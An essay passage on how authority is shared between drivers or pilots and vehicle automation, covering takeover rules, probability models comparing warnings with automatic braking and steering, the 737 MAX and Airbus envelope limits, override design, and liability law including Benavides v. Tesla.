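Cars can get some of that evidence from the driver's eyes. If the car announces a lane change and the driver is watching the road, three seconds of silence may reasonably count as agreement, but if the driver's eyes are closed, the car should give a warning. Regulation 171 distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system initiates. For the second kind, the original text specifies at least three seconds' notice where possible, but leaves other provisions blank. The UN forum for vehicle rules later agreed to remove the regulation's references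 to system-initiated manoeuvres. It did so, according to GlobalAutoRegs, because nobody had yet proposed approving these manoeuvres, so the references could mislead. Norway's reservation about the 2026 draft concerns the same manoeuvres, in which the driver's only part may be not to object.

Even an attentive driver may stay silent without agreeing, because they missed the announcement or don't know how to refuse. Treating silence as consent is safest when the proposal is conspicuous, refusal is easy and the driver can still reverse the result.

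### The preferred option or the safest one?

Under the rule Rothfuß describes, the car in the city example turns right if the driver is absent, because that is the quickest way to the destination. This makes sense if the driver is merely slow to answer, since the car has to go somewhere and the driver can choose differently at the next junction. But if the driver has fainted, arriving 20 units of time sooner no longer matters.

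Systems in service use a different standard when they act for an absent human than when they make ordinary proposals. When a driver is unavailable, the UN rules let the car stop but do not authorise it to complete the trip in the way its software rates best. Autoland gives up the original destination and selects an airport based on factors such as runway size, wind and rain.

When the driver is distracted, or their state is unknown, it may be best for the system to do less. Under Regulation 171, a system that temporarily cannot tell where the driver is looking must not take the car out of its lane, which leaves more decisions open for when the driver looks up. A sudden stop would be a disproportionate response to a few seconds of inattention, and on a fast road it could cause a crash.

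An unattended machine restricted to the safest option still has to make a consequential judgement about which option that is. If a car stops in its own lane on a motorway, the traffic behind may hit it. Crossing to the hard shoulder makes that less likely, but the car has to change lanes with nobody supervising. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is reduced as far as the circumstances allow, and the software has to work out where that is.

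### How the human gets the lead back

A returning driver may be conscious but not yet ready to drive. The main danger is a gap in which neither the automation nor the driver is in control. The HAVEit cars therefore kept control until there was clear evidence that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. The prototype of Baltzer and colleagues likewise rejects a request for more manual control if the driver presses the button without touching the control device.

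Regulation 157 applies a similar test. During a demand to take over or a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver can regain control by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also regain control by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During an emergency manoeuvre, however, the car may delay the handover until the risk of collision has passed. If a minimum risk manoeuvre has brought the car to a standstill, the car must not move off again without manual input.

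The regulation's introduction says that the driver can always "override" the system. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed replacing this word with "deactivate", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The regulation defines an override as driver input that takes priority while the system is still active, whereas deactivation switches the system off. The new wording would therefore describe the driver as regaining the lead by ending the cooperation.

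Distraction raises a further problem because it can come and go several times a minute. HAVEit's cars gave a drowsy or distracted driver more of the driving to do, to draw the driver back into the task. Rothfuß objects to the opposite approach, in which the car chooses the manoeuvre only while the driver is distracted, because the car may have to give up a choice based on information that the driver lacks.

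Suppose the car in the city example has chosen to turn right, and the driver looks up just before the junction. The driver sees the queue but not the rest of the route, and switches to going straight on. With the original figures, handing back the decision adds 20 units of travel time. Worse, the driver made the choice after only a glance.

The objection is valid, but it doesn't justify letting the machine keep the lead whenever its choice is well founded, because its choice is always well founded by its own scores. If a lorry has blocked the right turn and the car's software has not registered it, the driver's late glance saves 40 units. A car that kept to its decisions because of their high scores would keep to this mistaken one too. Decoupling carries a similar risk. In the design by Baltzer and colleagues, the driver regains influence by steering towards the automation's chosen path,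 so a driver who wakes up and sees a better way out may have trouble taking it.

A designer can avoid much of this by returning authority to the human without automatically reopening the machine's decision. When the driver looks up, the car can restore the right to decide at once but continue with the right turn, show the reason ("straight on: 20 longer"), and change course only if the driver objects. A careless glance then doesn't undo a sound choice, but a driver who has seen the lorry can still correct a bad one. Objecting has to be easy, because the machine has the advantage of setting the default. If the car is already halfway through the turn, even a fully attentive driver may have to wait for the next junction.

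## Should the machine ever overrule a human who is present?

Suppose a driver is awake and watching the road but about to make a mistake. Under the leader-follower rule, the car may warn the driver but not intervene. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this is right only in some contexts. People overlook things, misread them or fail to foresee what will happen next, and even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may not have time to respond. For such cases they defend machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine decides to take authority from the human temporarily. They acknowledge that this breaks the principle of human final authority as Billings stated it.

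Their argument gives a machine grounds to intervene only when the driver omits a necessary action or starts an inappropriate one. Braking is necessary when the car ahead brakes hard, for example, and changing lanes is inappropriate when a faster car is coming up from behind in the other lane. All other actions are allowable, which means that the driver may do them or not. At the city junction described earlier, turning right and going straight on are both allowable, so the argument does not entitle the car to impose its quicker route.

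### A driver who fails to brake

In the first case, the car ahead slows rapidly and the driver behind does nothing. The computer monitors the traffic and, if it detects danger, checks whether the driver is braking. If not, it can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the two responses with a small probability model, which uses these symbols:

- U and S are the true state of the traffic, unsafe or safe.
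- A and NA are the true state of the driver, taking action (here, braking) or taking no action.
- Quotation marks indicate the computer's judgement, which may be wrong. "U" means that the computer has classed the traffic as unsafe, and "NA" that it has detected no braking.
- IA means that the driver initiates the action after a warning.
- P(X|Y) is the probability of X given Y. P("U"|U) is therefore the share of unsafe situations that the computer recognises, and P("U"|S) is the share of safe ones that it mistakes for unsafe.

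Take a situation that really is unsafe, with a driver who really is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, detects that the driver is not braking, and gets a response from the driver. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent of each other, the probabilities multiply:

P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

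Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so the last factor drops out:

P(braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 98% of failures to brake, and that drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 65% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7), and automatic braking would prevent about 93% (0.95 × 0.98).

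Removing a factor from a product of probabilities can never lower the result, because no probability exceeds 1. Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, however poor the sensors are. This follows partly from the model's assumption that the brakes, once triggered, always work in time. The result still corrects the common intuition that a machine with imperfect sensors should only warn, since a danger that the sensors miss triggers neither a warning nor braking.

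Imperfect sensors matter more when the road is safe. If the driver is rightly not braking and the computer wrongly detects danger, it intervenes with probability

P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This is the same for both responses, but the consequences differ. A false warning is a nuisance and erodes trust, whereas a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. (The computer can also overlook that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan consider this rare, because a car's electronics can easily register the brake pedal, and fairly harmless, because the car merely brakes a little harder than the driver expected.)

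### Why false brakings outnumber prevented accidents

Dangerous situations are rare, so even a low rate of false detections produces many false interventions. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is dangerous and that the computer mistakes 1% of safe situations for dangerous ones. In a million situations in which the driver is not braking, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are safe. With the other numbers as before, the results are:

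| Per million situations | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 65 | 93 |
| Accidents not prevented | 35 | 7 |
| False interventions | about 9,800 | about 9,800 |

The car brakes for no reason about 105 times for every accident it prevents. Automatic braking prevents 28 more accidents than a warning does, but it also causes 9,800 false brakings. Assuming false warnings do no harm, braking is better only if fewer than one false braking in 350 causes an accident as bad as the ones automatic braking prevents.

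False alarms are also a problem for the warning system. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because collisions are so rare. In the example, fewer than one warning in 100 is genuine. Drivers are unlikely to keep responding to 70% of such warnings. If they respond to only 30%, the warnings prevent 28 accidents instead of 65.

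One remedy is to have the computer decide later, when it has collected more information and will mistake fewer safe situations for dangerous ones. But if the driver has to do the braking, a later alert leaves less time to identify the hazard and respond, as Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis from MIT. Automatic braking doesn't require this time, so it can start later. If waiting reduces false detections from 1% to 0.01% and the car can still stop, there are only 98 false brakings per million situations, about one for each accident prevented.

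The sensible design is therefore to warn early and brake late. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a Japanese system that tightened the seat belt and warned the driver, then braked if the driver was slow to respond. But at the time, Japanese carmakers offered it only to make collisions less severe, because regulators feared that drivers would stop watching the road if the car could avoid collisions by itself.

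Inagaki doubts that drivers would come to rely on automatic emergency braking. A driver who leaves the speed to cruise control gains time to relax or look for a turning. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so relying on it frees no useful time, and a driver who did rely on it would have no chance to step in if it failed. This argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it fits rare interventions better than frequent ones.

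Automatic braking has since moved closer to being compulsory. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a standard for light vehicles in May 2024. The standard gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a move to postpone that deadline.

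### A driver who changes lanes into danger

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, the driver is about to do something wrong. The computer infers from more frequent glances at the side mirror that the driver intends to change lanes, and it detects a faster car approaching from behind in the next lane. Now A means that the driver is about to change lanes, and U means that doing so would be unsafe.

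The computer can respond in three ways. It can warn the driver. It can apply soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets a driver who pushes harder change lanes anyway. Or it can apply hard protection, which disregards the driver's steering for a while. If BO means that the driver breaks off the lane change, the chances of preventing the accident are:

- Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)
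- Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Suppose the computer recognises 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of dangers, and drivers heed 70% of warnings and give way 80% of the time when the steering wheel stiffens. A warning then prevents 60% of the accidents, soft protection 68% and hard protection 86%.

All three misfire equally often during a safe lane change, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but the driver experiences very different things:

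| Situation | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lane change that the computer judges unsafe | Driver hears a needless warning | Driver has to push harder | Driver cannot change lanes |
| No lane change intended | Driver hears a needless warning | Driver probably notices nothing | Driver probably notices nothing |

The bottom row favours both kinds of protection, since a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't feel that it has become stiff or ineffective. This holds only if the system is silent, because an alert makes protection as annoying as a false warning.

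False detections are harder to avoid here than in the braking case. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that no single threshold suits everyone, because a gap that alarms one driver is ample for another. The computer must also infer an intention, which is much less certain than reading a brake pedal. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes an algorithm that used eye movements to detect when drivers were distracted by mental arithmetic. Across four drivers, it detected between 59% and 88% of the distracted periods and raised false alarms in 5% to 17% of the undistracted ones. Distraction is not the same as an intention to change lanes, and the study dates from 2008, but rates like these fall far short of the 98% assumed for braking.

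Even perfect detection of a driver's intention would not reveal the reason for it. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (roughly, "Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"; Inagaki, 2018) gives the example of a tanker full of petrol that brakes suddenly in front of a car too close to stop. The driver swerves towards the next lane, where another car is approaching, and may well rather risk a collision there than hit the tanker. Soft protection permits that choice, but hard protection steers the car straight at the tanker even as the driver turns the wheel.

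Inagaki chooses between soft and hard protection using a distinction from the psychology of error. A mistake is an action that follows from a wrong intention, while a slip is an action the person did not intend. A driver who changes lanes may be making a mistake or may have a good reason, and the machine cannot reliably tell which, so soft protection is safer, although it will let some real mistakes through. A driver who stamps on the accelerator in a car park has almost certainly slipped and meant to brake, so hard protection, which blocks the acceleration and brakes, does what the driver intended.

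### Results from driving simulators

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, compared warnings with automatic action in a simulator with ten students, who had to do mental arithmetic as they drove. In some runs, a lane closure forced them to change lanes while a faster car was in their blind spot. In others, a car cut in ahead of them and braked. Each situation occurred 20 times with each kind of support:

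| Collisions in 20 encounters | No support | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car in the blind spot (automatic steering) | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cuts in and brakes (automatic braking) | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The braking result agrees with the model, but the steering result doesn't, since the model predicts that hard protection never does worse than a warning. With so few collisions, the difference may be chance, but it may also arise because the model assumes every intervention succeeds once the computer has triggered it.

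Later experiments supported hard protection more clearly. Inagaki and Sheridan report that, in both of their cases, warnings were less effective than automatic action when drivers disregarded them. Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, found that hard protection prevented more collisions with a car in the blind spot than soft protection did. But in the experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so they could not show what harm hard protection does when the computer is wrong.

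Alzamili (2020) tested this directly in a doctoral thesis from Tsukuba, *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*. Forty-eight drivers came up behind a slower vehicle and had to change lanes. Half had soft protection, which raised steering-wheel resistance from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. The other half had hard protection, which disconnected the wheel and kept the car in its lane. In half the dangerous events, the hazard was a car in the blind spot, which both systems could detect. The other half included hazards that neither system could detect: a car overtaking at 100 km/h, or a vehicle ahead that stopped suddenly just after the system had intervened because of a motorbike in the next lane. Braking alone could hardly prevent a collision with the stopped vehicle, so the driver had to steer.

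| Crashes in 48 events | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards within the design: side collisions | 6 | 0 |
| Hazards within the design: rear-end collisions | 1 | 3 |
| Hazards outside the design: side collisions | 23 | 20 |
| Hazards outside the design: rear-end collisions | 9 | 20 |

Drivers with hard protection crashed 4 fewer times than those with soft protection in the 48 events the system was designed to handle, but 8 more times in the 48 it was not. Over all 96 events, they crashed 43 times, against 39 with soft protection, but these totals depend on the experimenter's choice to put half the events outside the system's design. At these rates, hard protection would lead to fewer crashes overall if less than a third of dangerous events fell outside the design. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small and it counts all crashes as equally bad. Still, the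 relevant measure is how often the system meets a hazard its designers did not provide for, and a manufacturer may not know that when the car goes on sale.

Drivers with hard protection were also slower to brake. Alzamili suggests that the automatic steering distracted them, because turning the wheel no longer had its usual effect. Drivers who felt the wheel stiffen could still steer the car themselves.

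Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* describes this experiment and a second one, in which the systems could detect every hazard. Four groups of ten drivers each faced four dangerous situations. Without support they crashed in 27 of 40 cases, with soft protection in 10, and with hard protection in none. Soft protection was least effective when the other car was in the blind spot, where drivers who felt resistance could see no reason for it.

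The fourth group had an adaptive system, which stiffened the wheel if the driver could have seen the other car and took over the steering only if the car was hidden in the blind spot. This group crashed 5 times. The design is attractive because the machine overrules the driver only when it has information the driver cannot get. But it prevented fewer crashes than hard protection did, as one would expect in an experiment where the machine was always right.

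In a third experiment, 42 drivers practised with the adaptive system. They crashed in 77 of 168 events without it, in 26 with it after reading the manual, and then in 8 and 0 as they received practical training. They met the same four kinds of hazard every time, so they may have learned to expect the hazards as well as to use the system. Still, the fall from 26 to 0 suggests that much of what looks like a flaw in soft protection happens because drivers don't yet understand why the wheel has gone stiff.

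### Stability control and the Boeing 737 MAX

Electronic stability control overrides what the driver's controls would do at that moment, but only to take the car where the driver is steering. It compares the driver's steering with the way the car is actually turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct any difference. A driver could not do this even with perfect reactions, because the brake pedal acts on all four wheels together. Inagaki (2011) therefore counts stability control among the systems that extend the driver's capabilities, as distinct from those that replace the driver.

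The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a single sensor gave false readings shortly after take-off. The pilots repeatedly brought the nose back up, but MCAS kept pushing it down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025, *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*).

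Formally, the pilots had the final say, since they could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column or cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. But the software started again five seconds after they released the switch. Before cutting the power, they had to work out what was wrong amid several misleading warnings, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but then could not move the stabiliser far enough by hand at the speed they were flying. In terms of the earlier ordering, the pilots had the authority to overrule the machine but not the ability. The accident at Nagoya 24 years earlier had shown a similar gap, when a pilot pushed against a stabiliser that the autopilot controlled.

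Stability control and MCAS differed more in how they behaved when something went wrong than in formal rank. Stability control uses the driver's steering as the target for its own action. MCAS relied on one sensor and ignored what the pilots were doing, except that it paused while they used the trim switch. Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate too steep an angle, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling on the column.

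### Flight-envelope limits at Airbus and Boeing

Airliners also have limits that keep them within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which they can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers pass on the pilot's commands, designers can make these limits hard or soft.

Airbus chose hard limits for the A320, which entered service in 1988, and has kept them since. In normal operation the computers won't let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees, raise its nose beyond 30 degrees or exceed a load of 2.5 times gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also prevent a stall. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777 and the 787. Beyond a bank of 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further. (The 737 MAX has older, largely mechanical controls and no comparable set of limits.)

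Hard limits make it simpler to respond to an emergency. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get the steepest climb available, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Soft limits let the pilot exceed them in an emergency when the alternative is worse than damaging the aircraft. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell out of control over the Pacific, and the crew recovered with a pull of about five times gravity. This tore off parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed safely. However, hard limits might have prevented the dive, which began when the crew let the aircraft roll over after an engine lost power.

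Hard limits can also fail when the data behind them are wrong. In 2008, faulty data on a Qantas Airbus A330 made the computers react to a stall that was not happening. The aircraft pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people. Airbus computers normally drop the hard limits when they detect unreliable data, but this can leave the pilots without protection at a difficult moment. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection was lost. A pilot then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea.

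The safety record can't settle which approach is better, because accidents are too rare and the two makers' aircraft differ in too many other ways. But both companies leave the pilot to decide where the aircraft goes. That may be why hard limits are easier to defend in an airliner, where pilots almost never have a good reason to stall, than in a car changing lanes, where drivers sometimes have a good reason to swerve.

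### Should people always have an override?

Jalaeian and colleagues argue that users should always be able to take full control, because people remain responsible for the outcome even while the automation is acting. They make this one of their design rules, "Defer to People", and add that a formal override is not enough if the machine's advice has already swayed the person's judgement. For car steering, Ercan, Carvalho and colleagues similarly prefer systems that apply a force to the wheel, because systems that set the steering angle may inadvertently take away the driver's ultimate authority (*Torque-based steering assistance for collision avoidance during lane changes*).

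The best reason to let a human override the machine is that the machine may be unable to detect its own errors. If a sensor is faulty, or the software has no category for the hazard, its internal checks may still indicate that it should intervene. A person who can see what is wrong is then the last safeguard. Software errors also repeat, because a design flaw is present in every vehicle with the same software, while a driver's misjudgement usually causes only one crash. The second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

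However, an override helps only people who have the time and information to use it well. In the simulator, some drivers pushed through soft protection into a car they could not see. Pedal confusion is an even clearer case, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press harder when the car fails to stop. If the system treated pressing harder as an override, it would allow the error it exists to prevent.

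*A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016) describes a conflict as undesirable when the human is right and desirable when the machine is right. Whether people should be able to override the machine therefore depends on how often they are right when they resist an intervention, not on how often they drive or fly well. If wrongly blocking a person does as much harm as wrongly giving way, an override is worth having when people who resist are right more than half the time. Drivers pressing the wrong pedal are almost never right to resist, and pilots approaching a stall with working sensors probably seldom are. Drivers swerving around a sudden obstacle are right much more often, and the pilots in both 737 MAX accidents were right to resist.

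A human's resistance can also be evidence that the machine is wrong. When two trained pilots repeatedly counter the same command, the sensor is more likely to be wrong, and a well-designed system would stop and let them fly. Pressing harder on the accelerator isn't evidence of this kind, because a driver who has slipped and a driver who urgently needs to move would both do it. An override for that system needs a signal that a slip wouldn't produce, such as lifting the foot and pressing again, or using a separate button.

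## Does human leadership settle who is legally liable?

A driver who can always overrule the car seems the natural person to hold responsible for what it does. Rothfuß gives this liability reason for human leadership, writing that a human in the lead "clearly stays responsible for the decisions of the entire human-machine system". Rothfuß doesn't argue for the claim but cites a 2020 paper by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, *Conflicts in Human-Machine Systems as an Intersection of Bio- and Technosphere*, which covers ways for people and machines to resolve conflicts and borrows ideas from biology and the martial art aikido. Because this is an engineering paper, the claim still needs to be tested against the law.

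The idea that human leadership settles liability could mean that the human leader is liable, or that nobody else is. The difference matters because people want different things from a liability rule. The public wants someone whom a court can punish or ban from driving. Victims want compensation, so they care less about who made the decision than about who can pay. Manufacturers want protection from claims, which they get only if the human's liability excludes their own.

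In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, a legal article on military teams of people and machines, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) argue that liability will depend on how the two actually interact. In one scenario, a pilot attacks a convoy that drones have classed as a legitimate target. The drones have misread their sensor data, and the vehicles are full of refugees. The pilot made the final decision, but that does not settle who is liable. A criminal court would have to establish what the pilot knew, since serious crimes generally require intent or recklessness. A civil court deciding on compensation could also consider the liability of whoever built or supplied the drones.

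### What traffic law requires of the driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds most European countries but not the United States, comes close to requiring human leadership. Every moving vehicle must have a driver who can control it at all times. Two amendments have loosened these requirements. Since 2016, systems that influence the driving have complied with the treaty if they meet UN technical rules or if the driver can override or switch them off. Since July 2022, an automated driving system can satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with the law of the country it is driving in. The treaty governs how states regulate traffic, but each state decides who pays after a crash.

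Under German law, a pedestrian hit by an automated car can claim compensation without finding out whether the driver or the software chose the manoeuvre. With few exceptions, the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper, normally its owner, to compensate people injured by its operation, even if nobody was at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

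Drivers' duties have shrunk as cars have taken over more of the driving. Since 2017, drivers in Germany using a highly automated system may turn away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or is obviously no longer in the conditions it was built for. The UN rules on unavailable drivers, described earlier, govern what the car must do. Whoever activates the system still counts as the driver, but a driver who was properly ready to take over has a good defence if the software makes a sudden mistake. The Act also doubles the ceiling on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving, from €5 million to €10 million per accident.

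Germany went further in 2021 and admitted driverless cars in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who may be miles away, can switch the vehicle off. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. This is a nearly pure case of human leadership at the decision level. Yet the vehicle's keeper remains liable to victims regardless of fault, and must also insure the supervisor.

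Britain has moved liability away from the person in the seat more openly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. While the system is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine or suspend the company behind the authorisation. The user loses this immunity if they fail to respond in time to a demand to take over, and they stay responsible for things like insurance and roadworthiness. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates people injured while the car was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

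| Human's position | Who answers for bad driving | Who compensates an injured bystander first |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: driver using a highly automated system | Driver, if not ready to take over | Keeper's insurer |
| Germany: remote technical supervisor | Supervisor, for breaches of the supervisor's own duties | Keeper's insurer |
| Britain: driver supervising an assistance system | Driver | Driver's insurer, if the driver was at fault |
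| Britain: user-in-charge of an authorised self-driving car | Company behind the authorisation | Car's insurer |

A user-in-charge can still take the wheel, and so in engineering terms has authority over the car, but that authority doesn't make the user liable for its driving. Under the Act, liability depends mainly on whether the person had to watch the road, not on whether he or she could have overruled the car. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the scheme fully into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver who uses an assistance system has the same duties as any other driver.

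### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for a tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For cars, the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval largely apply instead of the Act.

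Article 14 requires companies to give the human the means to lead, much as Billings wanted aircraft designers to do for pilots. It does not make the overseer liable for the system's errors. If a company put someone in charge without training, or with a stop button that took effect too late, those arrangements could be used against it in court.

Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, notes that phrases such as "effectively overseen" leave a lot of room for interpretation, and expects that courts will have to supplement the written standards. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have dealt with some of these questions, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. Victims therefore have to rely on national fault rules and on product liability.

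### When a careless human uses a defective machine

Fault depends on a person's conduct, so a driver is negligent if he or she takes less care than a reasonable person would. Under strict product liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm.

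Proving that the driver was negligent does not prove that the car was free of defects. If a driver is looking at a phone and the car's emergency braking is defective, the crash might not have happened had the driver looked up or had the brakes worked. Both failings are then causes, and a court has to divide the cost. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from either party, who must then seek a contribution from the other. The choice between these rules matters a great deal when one party is an individual with limited insurance.

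Under Article 13 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer owes full compensation for harm caused by a defect even if someone else's act or omission contributed to it. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the sum. If a defective car and its driver's negligence together injure a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover in full from the manufacturer, but the driver may lose part or all of their own claim.

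The directive also expressly covers software. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use a product when judging how safe it should be, and the directive's preamble treats lapses of concentration as a foreseeable kind of misuse. This is a problem for any manufacturer that relies on a human to supervise a machine for hours without a break. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which already had the same rule about other people's contributions.

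### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case tested the argument that human leadership settles liability, and the human leader was plainly at fault. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home through Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes what happened. McGee dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. Because he was pressing the accelerator, the car was doing about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. It went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

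McGee was the leader and the car the follower under the engineers' rule. Tesla (2025) made this central to its defence, arguing in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was doing that.

The victims' side replied that the car should have had three features it lacked:

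- "geofencing", which would have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's own lane.

Tesla's instructions warned drivers not to use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, but the car let them do so. It measured drivers' attention by the force on the steering wheel, which some owners imitated with an orange or a water bottle. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that journey. An expert for the victims testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

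A machine follower can be defective even when it obeys, if it lets the human lead badly too easily. None of these complaints is that the car disobeyed. The complaint about strikeouts is closer to the opposite, because the car kept assisting a driver even though its own records showed repeated inattention.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), it set compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share of that was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had settled with the victims separately for an undisclosed sum, was not a defendant, and will not pay the remaining $86.4 million. Under the EU's rule, the same findings would have made Tesla liable for the whole $129 million, with a right to pursue McGee for his share. (A European court would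 probably have set a much lower figure, and would be unlikely to add punitive damages.)

The verdict shows that a human leader's fault can reduce the damages a manufacturer owes without eliminating them. The result might have been different if McGee had sued, because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concluded that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries, but warned that the $242 million verdict might not survive an appeal.

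Tesla's own publicity did not help its case. In a pretrial opinion, the judge mentioned a 2016 video that appeared to show a Tesla driving itself and told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". This plainly describes the human leader as a liability shield. The footage later turned out to have been staged.

### The appeal

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

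The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations defend the manufacturer in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. Both depend on what was known when the company made the car. The brief argues that none of the three features was standard in 2019, so consumers would not have expected them, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made the car brake for phantom threats. It also argues that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features discourages it from offering the first one.

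The phantom braking objection is serious, because false interventions can easily outnumber prevented accidents. But it doesn't apply to geofencing or driver cameras, and Cadillac had been selling a car with both since 2017. A feature also doesn't have to be standard to count as a reasonable alternative design. Tesla has a better argument on causation, because a driver who ignored so many warnings might have ignored a camera's warnings too. But McGee's admission that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention proves only that his inattention was one cause of the crash.

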